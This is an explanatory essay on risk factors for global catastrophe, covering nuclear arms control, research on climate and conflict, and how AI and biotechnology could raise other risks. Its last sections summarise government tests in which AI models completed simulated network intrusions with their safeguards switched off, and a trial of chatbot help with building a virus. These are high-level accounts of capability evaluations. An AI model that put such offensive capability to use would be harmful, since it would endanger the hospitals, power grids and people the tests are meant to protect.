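Hellman suggested avoiding part of the dispute by estimating and reducing only the frequency of major crises. Such crises have happened, so an analyst wouldn't need to guess the odds of something that never has. One reason to start with crises is that he thought the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than 10 per cent of the risk of the whole 66 years, in 0.13 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks 1962 was much safer than that could still agree that fewer such months would be better.

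### The main factors in 2026

In 2024 the National Academies observed that Russia, in its war in Ukraine, was the first nuclear power to threaten to use nuclear weapons during a large conventional war, and that it was occupying a working nuclear power plant. If tension raises the risk by every route, this was the most worrying of the changes they described.

Outsiders know much less about false alarms. Barrett and colleagues noted that, as of 2013, the American warning command had published no figures on them since the mid-1980s. The public record on stolen material is fuller but hard to interpret. The International Atomic Energy Agency had recorded at least 714 cases of theft or loss by 2015, but its database covers all kinds of radioactive material, most of which is useless for a nuclear bomb.

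New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump wanted a new agreement that included China, and China refused. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives estimates of about 4,000 warheads each for the United States and Russia, and a projection of about 1,000 for China by 2030.

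Much of the treaty had stopped working before it expired. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia stopped sending the required data in 2023. The expiry in February mainly removed the legal limit on numbers of weapons. Barrett and colleagues' fault tree doesn't include the number of warheads, so in their model the expiry doesn't directly change the chance of a mistaken launch. It could still make a war more destructive, and it could indirectly make one more likely if each government begins to suspect the other of building up its forces.

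The two countries did restore one security factor on the day the treaty expired, when they agreed to reopen high-level talks between their militaries, closed since 2021. Their negotiators also agreed that new arms control talks should start quickly, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

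Those six months passed without a new treaty. On 5 August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two countries were holding no arms control dialogue (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). He expected them to take a long time once they began.

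## Climate change as a threat multiplier and the evidence on conflict

Researchers who study climate change and conflict have far more data than analysts of nuclear war, who have almost no cases to study. Civil wars and riots are common, and weather stations have kept records for decades. Researchers still disagree about how much a hot or dry year adds to the risk of violence, and about whether the effect would be the same in a permanently warmer world.

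### The generals' phrase

In September 2006 the CNA Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the navy, convened a board of eleven retired generals and admirals to consider what climate change might mean for US security. Sherri Goodman, formerly the Pentagon official responsible for environmental security, directed the study. After eight months, the board reached four findings, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. One was that climate change acts as "a threat multiplier for instability" in some of the world's most volatile regions. Goodman and Baudu, in *Climate Change as a "Threat Multiplier"*, credit the board, under Goodman's leadership, with coining the term.

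CNA's *National Security and the Threat of Climate Change* (2007) looked 30 to 40 years ahead, about the time it takes to develop new military capabilities. It predicted natural and humanitarian disasters on a far larger scale than those at the time, and a fall in already low living standards in many Asian, African and Middle Eastern countries. Governments there would be unable to meet their people's needs, and political instability would follow. Another of the report's four findings was that climate change would add to tensions even in stable regions. The word "multiplier" fits that finding less well, because a risk close to zero is still close to zero when doubled.

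The phrase "threat multiplier" let the board warn about climate change without claiming that it causes wars alone, because a multiplier acts on threats that already exist. This helped because critics often accuse anyone who connects climate with war of environmental determinism, the idea that climate by itself decides what societies do. The board used stronger language in a follow-up report, which called climate change a "catalyst for conflict", as Mogelgaard (2014) noted in *Among Climate Threats, Military Leaders See Population Growth*.

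In *It's Time We Think beyond "Threat Multiplier" to Address Climate and Security* (2020), the political scientist Joshua Busby argues that the phrase is no longer useful. He accepts that it helped people recognise a link between climate and security. But it doesn't specify which combinations of conditions are dangerous, and researchers who can say only that "bad things go together" can't advise a government on what to do.

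Busby and his colleague Nina von Uexkull looked for countries with a recent history of conflict, a large share of workers in farming, and ethnic or other groups excluded from government. They found twenty countries, many in the Sahel, that were perennially at risk of conflict or humanitarian emergency because of their past conflicts and dependence on farming. Eleven of the twenty had severe water shortages in late 2018 and early 2019. Busby called the measure crude, and it doesn't test whether drought causes war, because past conflict was one of the criteria for choosing the countries. But it does suggest that food aid, other sources of income for farmers, and a share of power for the excluded groups might help.

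Some risk factors matter for only one kind of disaster. Building codes, for example, affect how many people a cyclone kills but do little about a drought. Busby, interviewed about his book *States and Nature* in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2022), named three conditions that make climate change most likely to damage security: a government too weak to deliver services, political institutions that exclude some groups, and foreign aid that is blocked or reaches only one side. Hegazi, Remling and colleagues, in *Beyond a “Threat Multiplier”* (2022), criticized the term for emphasizing climate change and neglecting the social and political conditions that determine its effects.

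Busby's objection is sound, but it applies more to the phrase "threat multiplier" than to the concept of a risk factor. Calling smoking a risk factor would be just as unhelpful if nobody had studied which diseases it makes more likely, in whom, and by how much.

### Comparing a place with itself

The most direct way to measure the link between climate and conflict is to see whether violence increases when the weather changes. *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict* (Hsiang, Burke and Miguel, 2013) combined 60 studies that did this, using 45 data sets. It excluded studies that compared different places, because places such as Norway and Nigeria differ in history, wealth and government as well as climate, and nobody can list every difference that might matter. Comparing Nigeria in a hot year with Nigeria in a cooler one largely avoids this problem.

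The basic model is

conflict(i, t) = β × climate(i, t) + μ(i) + θ(t) + ε(i, t)

where i is a place and t is a period, usually a year. The term μ covers whatever makes one place more violent than another all the time, and θ covers whatever affects every place in the same year, such as a world recession. The error term ε is what remains unexplained. Researchers want to know β, the change in conflict when the climate variable changes and the rest stays the same.

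Many researchers also hold income constant, because poor countries have more wars. Hsiang and colleagues excluded results obtained this way. If drought leads to war by making farmers poor, holding income constant removes the effect being studied, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that drought does not lead to war.

Hsiang and colleagues expressed each result as the percentage change in conflict for a change of one standard deviation in the climate, roughly an ordinary year-to-year swing in the place studied. In an average that gave more weight to the more precise studies, conflict between groups rose by 11.1 per cent and violence between individuals by 2.3 per cent. The medians, which the paper's summary gives, were about 14 and 4 per cent. For temperature alone, the weighted average for conflict between groups was 13.2 per cent. All 27 modern estimates involving temperature pointed towards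 more conflict in warmer conditions.

These percentages are relative, so if a country has a 2 per cent chance of civil war in a normal year, an 11.1 per cent increase raises it to about 2.2 per cent. Warming could have a larger effect, because Hsiang and colleagues expected inhabited places to warm by two to four standard deviations by 2050. At 13.2 per cent per standard deviation, that would mean 26 to 53 per cent more conflict between groups, if societies respond to lasting warmth as they respond to one hot year. The increase could be smaller, because farmers can change crops over thirty years but not in the middle of a heatwave. It could also be larger, because a village whose savings carry it through one failed harvest may not survive five.

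### The dispute over the average

Twenty-six researchers, Busby among them, disputed these results in a short paper led by the Norwegian political scientist Halvard Buhaug. Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues (2014), in *One effect to rule them all?*, made three objections:

- **The studies overlap.** Of 22 modern studies of conflict between groups, 19 included African countries. Counting the same wars several times makes the average look more certain than it is.
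- **They measure different things.** The outcomes ranged from land seizures without violence to major civil wars, and the climate events from heatwaves to heavy rain. Buhaug and colleagues compared the exercise to averaging the prices of apples and oranges.
- **The selection may be skewed.** The analysis used one climate variable from each study, in many cases the one with the strongest effect, and left out later papers that had reached different conclusions.

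Buhaug and colleagues then repeated the analysis using only civil conflicts, meaning fights between a government and an organised armed group, and all the main climate variables in each study. They also measured the effect of the previous period's climate, to make sure that the weather came before the fighting. The median effect was now 3.5 per cent, and the individual effects ranged from large decreases to large increases.

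The reply was angry. In Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014), *Reconciling climate-conflict meta-analyses*, the three alleged several errors, including a line of computer code that looked for a variable called "TI", failed to match "ti", and so dropped a large temperature effect. They also said that they had already tested for overlap. Even if the results of every pair of studies had a correlation of 0.7, their average would still differ significantly from zero. Their own versions of the new analysis gave these results:

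| Analysis of conflict between groups | Increase per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Hsiang and colleagues, original result | 11.1% |
| Buhaug and colleagues, civil conflict, previous period's climate | 3.5% |
| Hsiang and colleagues, the same with errors corrected | 3.9% |
| Hsiang and colleagues, current and previous periods combined | 4.1% |
| Hsiang and colleagues, the same for temperature alone | 11.2% |

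The combined figures matter because a hot year might only bring forward a war that would have started the following year anyway. In that case, conflict would increase in one year and decrease in the next.

The corrected figure of 3.9 per cent is close to the 3.5 per cent it was meant to correct. The two sides mainly disagreed about whether the true effect could be zero, and they were partly answering different questions. Suppose a fertiliser raises yields by 4 per cent on average across a thousand farms, but the effect on individual farms ranges from a 20 per cent loss to a 28 per cent gain. The average gain is well established, but a farmer who buys the fertiliser may still get a lower yield. Hsiang and colleagues were right that a wide range of effects doesn't make the average zero, but the average is also, as Buhaug and colleagues argued, a poor guide to what a drought will do in any particular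 country.

Buhaug and Vestby (2014), in *Climate and conflict*, conceded a minor coding error and stood by the original concerns.

### What eleven experts thought

Five years later, Buhaug and Marshall Burke joined a panel that tried to settle the matter. Some panel members, in an account published by New Security Beat, described the two as among the most vociferous opponents in the earlier dispute. The panel's study, *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019), used *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting judgments. Each of the eleven experts gave probability estimates in an interview of six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. The interviews and the meeting produced 950 pages of transcripts.

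The panel considered only organised armed conflict within countries. Its members' best estimates of the share of conflict risk influenced by climate over the past century ranged from 3 to 20 per cent. They also listed 16 causes of conflict and ranked them by influence. They judged four to be particularly influential: low economic and social development, weak government, inequality between groups, and a recent history of violence. Climate ranked low, and the experts were more uncertain about its influence than about that of any other cause.

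The experts then estimated how often climate substantially raises the risk of conflict. Their average estimate was 5 per cent of conflicts so far. For a world about 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation, they put the probability of a substantial increase in risk at 13 per cent on average, rising to 26 per cent at about 4 °C. Individual answers for 4 °C ranged from 10 to 50 per cent. The experts had to assume that societies would be no richer or better governed than today's, so these are not forecasts for 2100.

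The experts had little confidence in any particular explanation of how climate affects conflict. Economic shocks and dependence on natural resources seemed the most likely, but each can raise or lower the risk of conflict. For example, a food shortage may make joining a rebel group more attractive, but it may also leave rebels too hungry to fight.

The 5 per cent includes conflicts that would have happened anyway, so it isn't an attributable fraction. If climate doubled the risk of each of those conflicts, half of them would have happened without it, and climate would account for only 2.5 per cent of all conflicts. Climate's influence also can't be removed altogether, because droughts occur naturally. The geographer Mike Hulme argued in *Climate, armed conflict and the problem of attribution slippage* that the panel had combined natural variation with human-caused change, so its estimate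 for the past doesn't show how much of the risk comes from greenhouse gases. He thought that cutting emissions might reduce future conflict a little, but that development, less inequality and better institutions would probably reduce it much more.

The experts in Mach and colleagues' study also estimated a 67 per cent chance that investment in addressing known causes of conflict could have reduced climate-related conflict risk so far, and a 57 per cent chance that it could do so in a world 4 °C warmer.

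### Drought and the war in Syria

Researchers also study the link by tracing the causes of a single war. Syria became the standard example because a severe drought struck a few years before the uprising of 2011. Kelley, Mohtadi and colleagues (2015), in *Climate change in the Fertile Crescent*, concluded that human influence had made a three-year drought of that severity two to three times more likely. The drought ruined crops, and many farming families moved to the cities. Kelley and colleagues wrote that the drought had a "catalytic effect" on political unrest in a country with poor government and unsustainable farming.

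The argument that climate change contributed to the Syrian civil war has three steps: emissions made the drought before the war more likely, the drought drove people to the cities, and the migrants contributed to the unrest that became the war. Selby, Dahi and colleagues (2017) examined each step in *Climate change and the Syrian civil war revisited* and found little merit in any of them.

They agreed that the north-east had suffered badly. In 2007–08 the city of Deir ez-Zor got 12 per cent of its normal rainfall and Qamishli 25 per cent, and both had their driest year on record. But most of western Syria, including Aleppo, Damascus and Homs, had more rain than usual, both in that year and over the three years from 2006 to 2009. Dara'a, the southern town where the uprising began, had close to average rainfall, although earlier writers had described it as crippled by drought. By 2009–10 rainfall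 in the north-east was back to about normal or above.

Selby and colleagues also doubted that emissions were to blame for the drought. Kelley and colleagues had looked for a drying trend across a region that covered parts of 14 countries besides Syria, and only a fifth of the rainfall records there showed a significant decline. Rainfall in dry regions can rise and fall for decades without a lasting trend, and most of the unusual dryness occurred in a single decade, 1999 to 2008. Selby and colleagues concluded that the drought had caused far less migration than others claimed, and that no solid evidence linked the migrants to the outbreak of war.

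Cullen Hendrix, a political scientist on Mach's panel, took a position between the two. Hendrix (2017) found the case for a climate signal in the drought "strong and convincing", but thought that Kelley and colleagues had done very little to show that the drought caused the war. A later article, *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War, Part II*, attributed much of the scarcity to politics and conflict. It blamed the exceptional severity of the crisis in the north-eastern province of Hasakah on the collapse of Syria's state-led farming model and on the province's position as an ethnically contested borderland.

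The disagreement is partly about what was claimed. Selby and colleagues distinguished four versions of the claim, in which climate was the final spark, the main cause, a significant contributor, or a contributor of unknown importance. They found phrases in Kelley and colleagues' paper that fit several of them. The weakest version can't be disproved, because nobody can show that a drought had no effect on a war. Selby and colleagues therefore asked whether there was "clear and reliable evidence" for a link, and put the burden of proof on those who asserted one.

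This was a fair standard for a claim that public figures had repeated as fact. Barack Obama said that climate-related drought had "helped fuel the early unrest", and Prince Charles called drought one of the major reasons for the war. The same standard is too strict for deciding how much risk to plan for, because a lack of solid evidence that the drought mattered doesn't show that it made no difference. Researchers can't observe what would have happened in Syria in 2011 if Hasakah had received more rain.

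### Studying peaceful places too

The choice of cases can make two things look linked when they aren't. Suppose 50 countries have a severe drought and war breaks out in five of them, while another 50 have no drought and war also breaks out in five. Drought makes no difference to how often war breaks out in this example, but a researcher who studied only the five wars that followed a drought would find a plausible story about failed crops in each.

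In 2018 Courtland Adams, Tobias Ide and two colleagues reviewed the literature in *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research* and found that its choice of cases was biased. Studies of a few cases concentrated on places that already had conflict, and researchers did not select countries for their climate risk. They also favoured places where research was convenient. Adams and colleagues concluded that the literature overstates the link between climate and conflict and can't explain why people often stay peaceful when the climate worsens. They also worried that it gives some countries a reputation for being naturally violent.

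Their criticism applies most strongly to case studies such as those of Syria. A study that follows the same countries for fifty years includes their peaceful years, so it can capture droughts that were not followed by war. Its results can still be misleading if nearly all the countries are in Africa.

Mach and colleagues recognised the same gap, noting that researchers had concentrated on places where climate had led to conflict, and that ethnographers had described communities that cooperated through hard times. They also pointed out that most of the evidence dates from after 1945, when colonial empires were breaking up and leaving weak new states. The effect of a drought on a state founded five years earlier may not be a good guide to its effect on the same state in 2050.

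### Attributing a flood

Scientists can say more about how climate change affects the weather than about how it affects conflict. In *extreme-event attribution*, they estimate how likely a flood or heatwave was in the actual climate and how likely it would have been without human influence. Because they can't observe a world without greenhouse gas emissions, they simulate one many times with models based on physics and compare the results with weather records.

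The usual measure is the *fraction of attributable risk*, or FAR:

FAR = 1 − p₀ / p₁

where p₀ is the chance of the event without human influence and p₁ is the chance with it. If climate change raises the yearly chance of a certain flood from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, the FAR is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds. In 300 years of the present climate, one would expect nine such floods, of which three would have come anyway. Nobody can say which three. (This is the attributable fraction of the epidemiologists with p set to 1, because the whole world has the warmer climate.)

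Kelley and colleagues' claim that the drought had become two to three times more likely corresponds to a fraction of attributable risk (FAR) of between a half and two thirds. Their dispute with Selby and colleagues over this claim shows that attribution can be difficult too, particularly for rainfall, though scientists are generally more confident about heatwaves. Even a perfect estimate of how climate change affected a drought would not show whether the drought contributed to a war.

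To take invented numbers, suppose climate change raises the yearly chance of a severe drought from 1 to 3 per cent, and such a drought doubles the chance of civil war that year from 2 to 4 per cent. The overall chance of war is then

without climate change: 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 4% = 2.02%

with climate change: 0.97 × 2% + 0.03 × 4% = 2.06%

Climate change is responsible for two thirds of the droughts but only about 2 per cent of the wars, since most wars start in years without a drought. Drought caused half of the wars that started in drought years, so climate change is responsible for a third of those wars (two thirds of a half). A politician speaking about one war after a drought and an official planning for all wars could therefore correctly quote very different figures.

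The 2 per cent figure depends on a guess that drought doubles the risk of war. Climate models cannot provide that number, because they can simulate rainfall over Hasakah in a world without fossil fuel emissions but not how the people of Dara'a would have acted in that world.

### The IPCC's position

The IPCC has become somewhat more willing to assert a link between climate and conflict. In its 2014 assessment, as quoted by Buhaug and colleagues, it found that research did not support "a strong positive relationship between warming and armed conflict". In its latest assessment of impacts (2022), it concluded with medium confidence that climate hazards have affected armed conflict within countries, but had high confidence that their influence was small compared with that of social, economic and political conditions. It also expected weather extremes, particularly drought, to affect conflict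 within countries more as the planet warms.

This is close to the view of Mach's panel, and it probably describes the evidence fairly. The corrected estimates of Hsiang and colleagues are compatible with it, because an increase of 4 or even 11 per cent in a country's risk is small compared with the difference in risk between a well-governed country and a badly governed one. But a small increase in many countries at once can still cause many deaths.

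### "Climate Endgame"

Civil wars are terrible but seldom threaten humanity as a whole. Luke Kemp and ten colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that scientists had neglected the worst possible results of climate change, including a global collapse and even human extinction. They gave four reasons for concern. One was that changes in climate had played a part in earlier collapses of societies and in mass extinctions. The other three were mainly indirect:

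- climate change could set off other disasters, such as wars between countries or outbreaks of disease;
- many smaller stresses, including food shortages and economic damage, could combine until systems fail together across the world;
- a hotter climate could make it impossible to recover from a different catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

Together, these routes would weaken all three defences in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme. Climate change would then do most of its damage as a risk factor. Ord similarly guessed that its indirect contribution was at least as large as its direct one. Kemp and colleagues proposed a research programme on warming above 3 °C and on how its effects might spread from one system to another.

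Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that catastrophic risks "should be neither understated nor overstated". They thought researchers already relied too much on extreme emissions scenarios that had become implausible. Kemp and colleagues answered that catastrophic outcomes were still plausible and neglected. Both sides have a point. A study that assumes fivefold growth in coal use is a poor guide to the likely future. But moderate emissions could also cause more warming than expected, and some of the proposed routes to catastrophe don't need extreme warming.

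A larger difficulty is that nobody has measured the indirect routes on the scale that *Climate Endgame* considers. Mach's panel left out wars between countries, and the studies that Buhaug and Hsiang disagreed about mostly concern riots and civil wars in poor countries that depend on farming. These studies suggest that a hot year makes such violence slightly more common. To estimate the risk of a global catastrophe from this finding, one would also need to know how often civil wars draw in nuclear powers, or how much a run of bad harvests reduces those powers' willingness to cooperate.

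## How AI and biotechnology could raise other risks

Writers on AI have described indirect routes to catastrophe similar to those Kemp and colleagues described for climate change, with even less data on the size of the effects. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) described such routes in detail in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. Much of the earlier work had concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with at least human-level ability across the board, whose aims might conflict with humanity's. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argued that systems that already existed in 2022, such as facial recognition and social media recommendation algorithms, could raise existential risk without ever becoming that capable. They called this a hypothesis and used Ord's definition of an existential risk factor.

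### A graph of indirect effects

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew a graph in which arrows run from AI, through the things it changes, to six sources of existential risk: nuclear weapons, biological threats, environmental damage, natural disasters, unaligned AGI and stable repressive regimes. The middle of the graph looks like this:

| What AI changes | How the effect spreads | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|
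| Relations between states | An AI arms race, or a war between great powers | Unaligned AGI, nuclear and biological risk, and the resources left for other dangers |
| Relations between states and companies | Lobbying and disputes over regulation | Political decisions |
| Relations between states and citizens | Surveillance | The risk of a stable repressive regime |
| Social media | Changes in how large groups behave | Political decisions, biological risk and environmental risk |
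| Cybersecurity | A shift in the balance between attack and defence | Relations between states |

AI could also contribute to two other risks directly, without intermediate factors. A malicious person could use it to design a pathogen, which would increase biological threats. Training large models also uses a lot of energy, which contributes to environmental damage.

Poor political decisions and a shortage of resources are general risk factors because they weaken the response to every danger. Social media algorithms promote whatever keeps people looking, which is often whatever makes them angry. Voters then become more polarised and elect politicians who refuse to compromise, so parliaments struggle to pass laws on urgent problems. Companies can also influence political decisions. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen gave the example of Australia, whose government proposed in February 2021 that online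 platforms should pay for the news they carried. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine, before the government reached an agreement with them.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen judged relations between states to be especially important because they affect five of the six sources of risk. They were less worried about surveillance because it affects only one. They rightly warned that such comparisons were "speculative at best". Counting arrows in their graph has the same weakness as counting routes to nuclear war, since one arrow may represent more risk than all the others together. The carbon emissions from training AI get one arrow in the graph. Their example was a model that produced 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while the world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year. Surveillance also gets one arrow, but a permanent repressive regime would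 itself be an existential catastrophe on Ord's definition, so this route to catastrophe is more direct than most of the others.

### Risks that are neither accidents nor misuse

Many of the ways AI and biotechnology could raise other risks involve neither malice nor malfunction. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) called such cases *structural risks*. Analysts at the time usually divided the dangers of AI into misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought this division drew attention to the last step in the causal chain. They wanted analysts to also ask how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

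The railways of 1914 are a historical example of a technology that may have raised the risk of war while working as intended and without being misused. Europe's armies depended on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis into a world war that few governments had wanted, though historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

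Zwetsloot and Dafoe used a version of the removal test to distinguish structural risks from accidents and misuse. If a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have prevented the harm, it can be adequately explained as an accident or misuse. If the risk would be about the same whoever was in charge, its cause is structural. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

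AI could steepen the slope in computer security. If it helps attackers more than defenders, governments will feel more pressure to break into each other's networks before a crisis starts, even if they only want to protect themselves. (They saw a similar danger in nuclear deterrence, if AI made it easier to find an enemy's missiles.)

"Structural" describes where a cause lies, whereas "risk factor" describes how it affects the chance or severity of a harm. A chatbot that helps a terrorist make a virus is a risk factor for a pandemic, even though the terrorist's use of it is misuse rather than a structural cause. The categories also overlap, because bad outcomes often involve a mix of malice, incompetence and bad incentives.

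### Capability, attempts and harm

Tests of AI models mostly measure what the models can do, and it takes other evidence to show that anyone is harmed. For deliberate attacks, a rough formula separates the parts:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

If AI raised each of the three factors by half, the expected harm would be about 3.4 times as large (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). If AI made a kind of attack ten times as likely to succeed but nobody attempted it, the expected harm from that attack would still be zero. Greater capability can also increase the number of attempts, because people may try something once they think they can do it.

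### Biological misuse

The main fear about chatbots in biology is that they could give a would-be bioterrorist the help of an experienced colleague he or she lacks. Written instructions leave out much of what laboratory workers know, such as what healthy cells look like or why a procedure keeps failing. A model that answers questions during lab work might fill those gaps.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked in four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and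 OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The tasks modelled the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

The main measure was how many volunteers completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 with chatbots did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Volunteers in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

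The trial is weak evidence that chatbots are harmless, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 per cent without chatbots and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results are compatible with chatbots cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it more than two and a half times.

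After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that chatbots make success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The same model gave a ratio of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks together, below the 2.7 obtained by multiplying the typical-task estimate across three steps. One likely reason is that the chatbot group did no better at assembling DNA, where the chatbots often supplied wrong sequences.

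The trial tested capability and found at most a modest gain for novices using mid-2025 models. Better models have appeared since, and Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case. The trial provides no evidence about attempted attacks or the harm they might cause. The volunteers had no wish to hurt anyone, and they were given an equipped laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to find. The attacker would then have to make something dangerous and release it.

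### Cheaper DNA

Cheaper DNA synthesis would be a risk factor even without chatbots. Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send them. Many viral sequences are public, so someone who wants a particular virus may not need to steal a sample. In 2002 American researchers announced that they had built infectious poliovirus from its published sequence. Lower prices could increase the number of attempts, because more people could afford one, and each person's chance of success, because someone who fails could afford to order again.

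Synthetic DNA fails the mechanism test for a pandemic because it infects nobody until someone turns it into a working virus. Hong and colleagues studied that later stage. They gave the volunteers 17 ready-made DNA fragments, so they did not test whether AI helps anyone obtain synthetic DNA.

DNA synthesis and AI help attackers at successive stages, so their effects tend to multiply. As a made-up example, suppose 1 in 100 would-be attackers could get the DNA they need, and 1 in 100 of those could make a virus from it. The chance of success is then 1 in 10,000. If cheaper synthesis doubles the chance of getting the DNA, and chatbots make the rest of the work 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the chance rises to 2.8 in 10,000. Adding the two increases instead would give only 2.4 in 10,000.

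The corresponding security factor is screening. Many DNA suppliers compare orders with the sequences of known pathogens and check who the customer is. If only some suppliers do this, a determined buyer can go to one that doesn't, or buy a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory. A rule that covered every supplier and every machine would stop more attackers, including those who get their advice from a textbook rather than from AI.

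### Cyberattacks on essential services

Hospitals, power grids and water companies depend on computer networks, so an attacker who controls those networks may be able to stop their services. AI could find the networks' weak points and carry out the many steps of an attack without a skilled human operator.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks using *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to work its way to a target. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack against a small company, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range focused on operational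 technology, the computers that run industrial machinery. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported soon afterwards that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. Neither range had active defenders.

A harder range, Zero Energy, represents a commercial research company and has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that those two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. The range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI said that it "was solved the first time we used it" (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's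 hardened cyber range* (2026).

Several things made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one standard Windows protection was off. A misconfigured router on the range also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports.

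These tests show capability. There is also some evidence of real attacks, because several governments reported AI-assisted ones in late 2026:

- The European Commission temporarily shut down several applications after an attack that it first detected on 22 October and later called "an AI generated cyber campaign". The attackers reportedly used ARTEX, a freely available program that runs attacks largely by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).
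- Canada's foreign ministry found a breach on 25 November in the system it uses to issue export permits, and had restored the system by 28 November.
- In Britain, an attack forced some services of the welfare and pensions department offline. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI tools had enabled it (ETV Bharat's *Canadian Government Detects Suspected AI-Assisted Cyberattack, Warns Some Services May Go Offline* (2026)).

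These cases show that attackers use AI and that some of their attacks do harm, but not how much of the harm AI added. The Canadian government said that many of the techniques and weaknesses were already well known, and that AI helps attackers find and use them faster. Some of the attacks might have succeeded without AI, just as some of the smokers would have fallen ill anyway. To show that attempts had increased, someone would need comparable counts from before and after the tools became available. CERT-EU, which protects the computer systems of EU institutions, has warned that attacks could become more frequent, but that is a forecast.

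The larger gap is between interrupting a service and causing mass deaths, since an interruption such as a three-day delay to an export permit kills nobody. Italy and Switzerland have warned of autonomous AI-driven attacks on organisations that run critical infrastructure. Such attacks are closer to the danger people fear, though an attack on a power company may not cause a blackout. In Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's graph, cybersecurity affects existential risk only through relations between states. For example, a government that found foreign intruders in its power grid might think they were the first stage of a war. This pathway is too narrow to cover smaller disasters, because a long power cut in winter can kill people without starting a war.

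### Persuasion and shared facts

People can respond to a pandemic or climate change only if enough of them agree on what is happening. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen worried about fake videos and social media algorithms. People may believe a fake video, and once fakes are common, a politician caught in a genuine recording can dismiss it as fake. Chatbots that argue with people one at a time could also weaken that agreement about what is happening.

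Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The average shifts, compared with a chat about something unpolitical, were:

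| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

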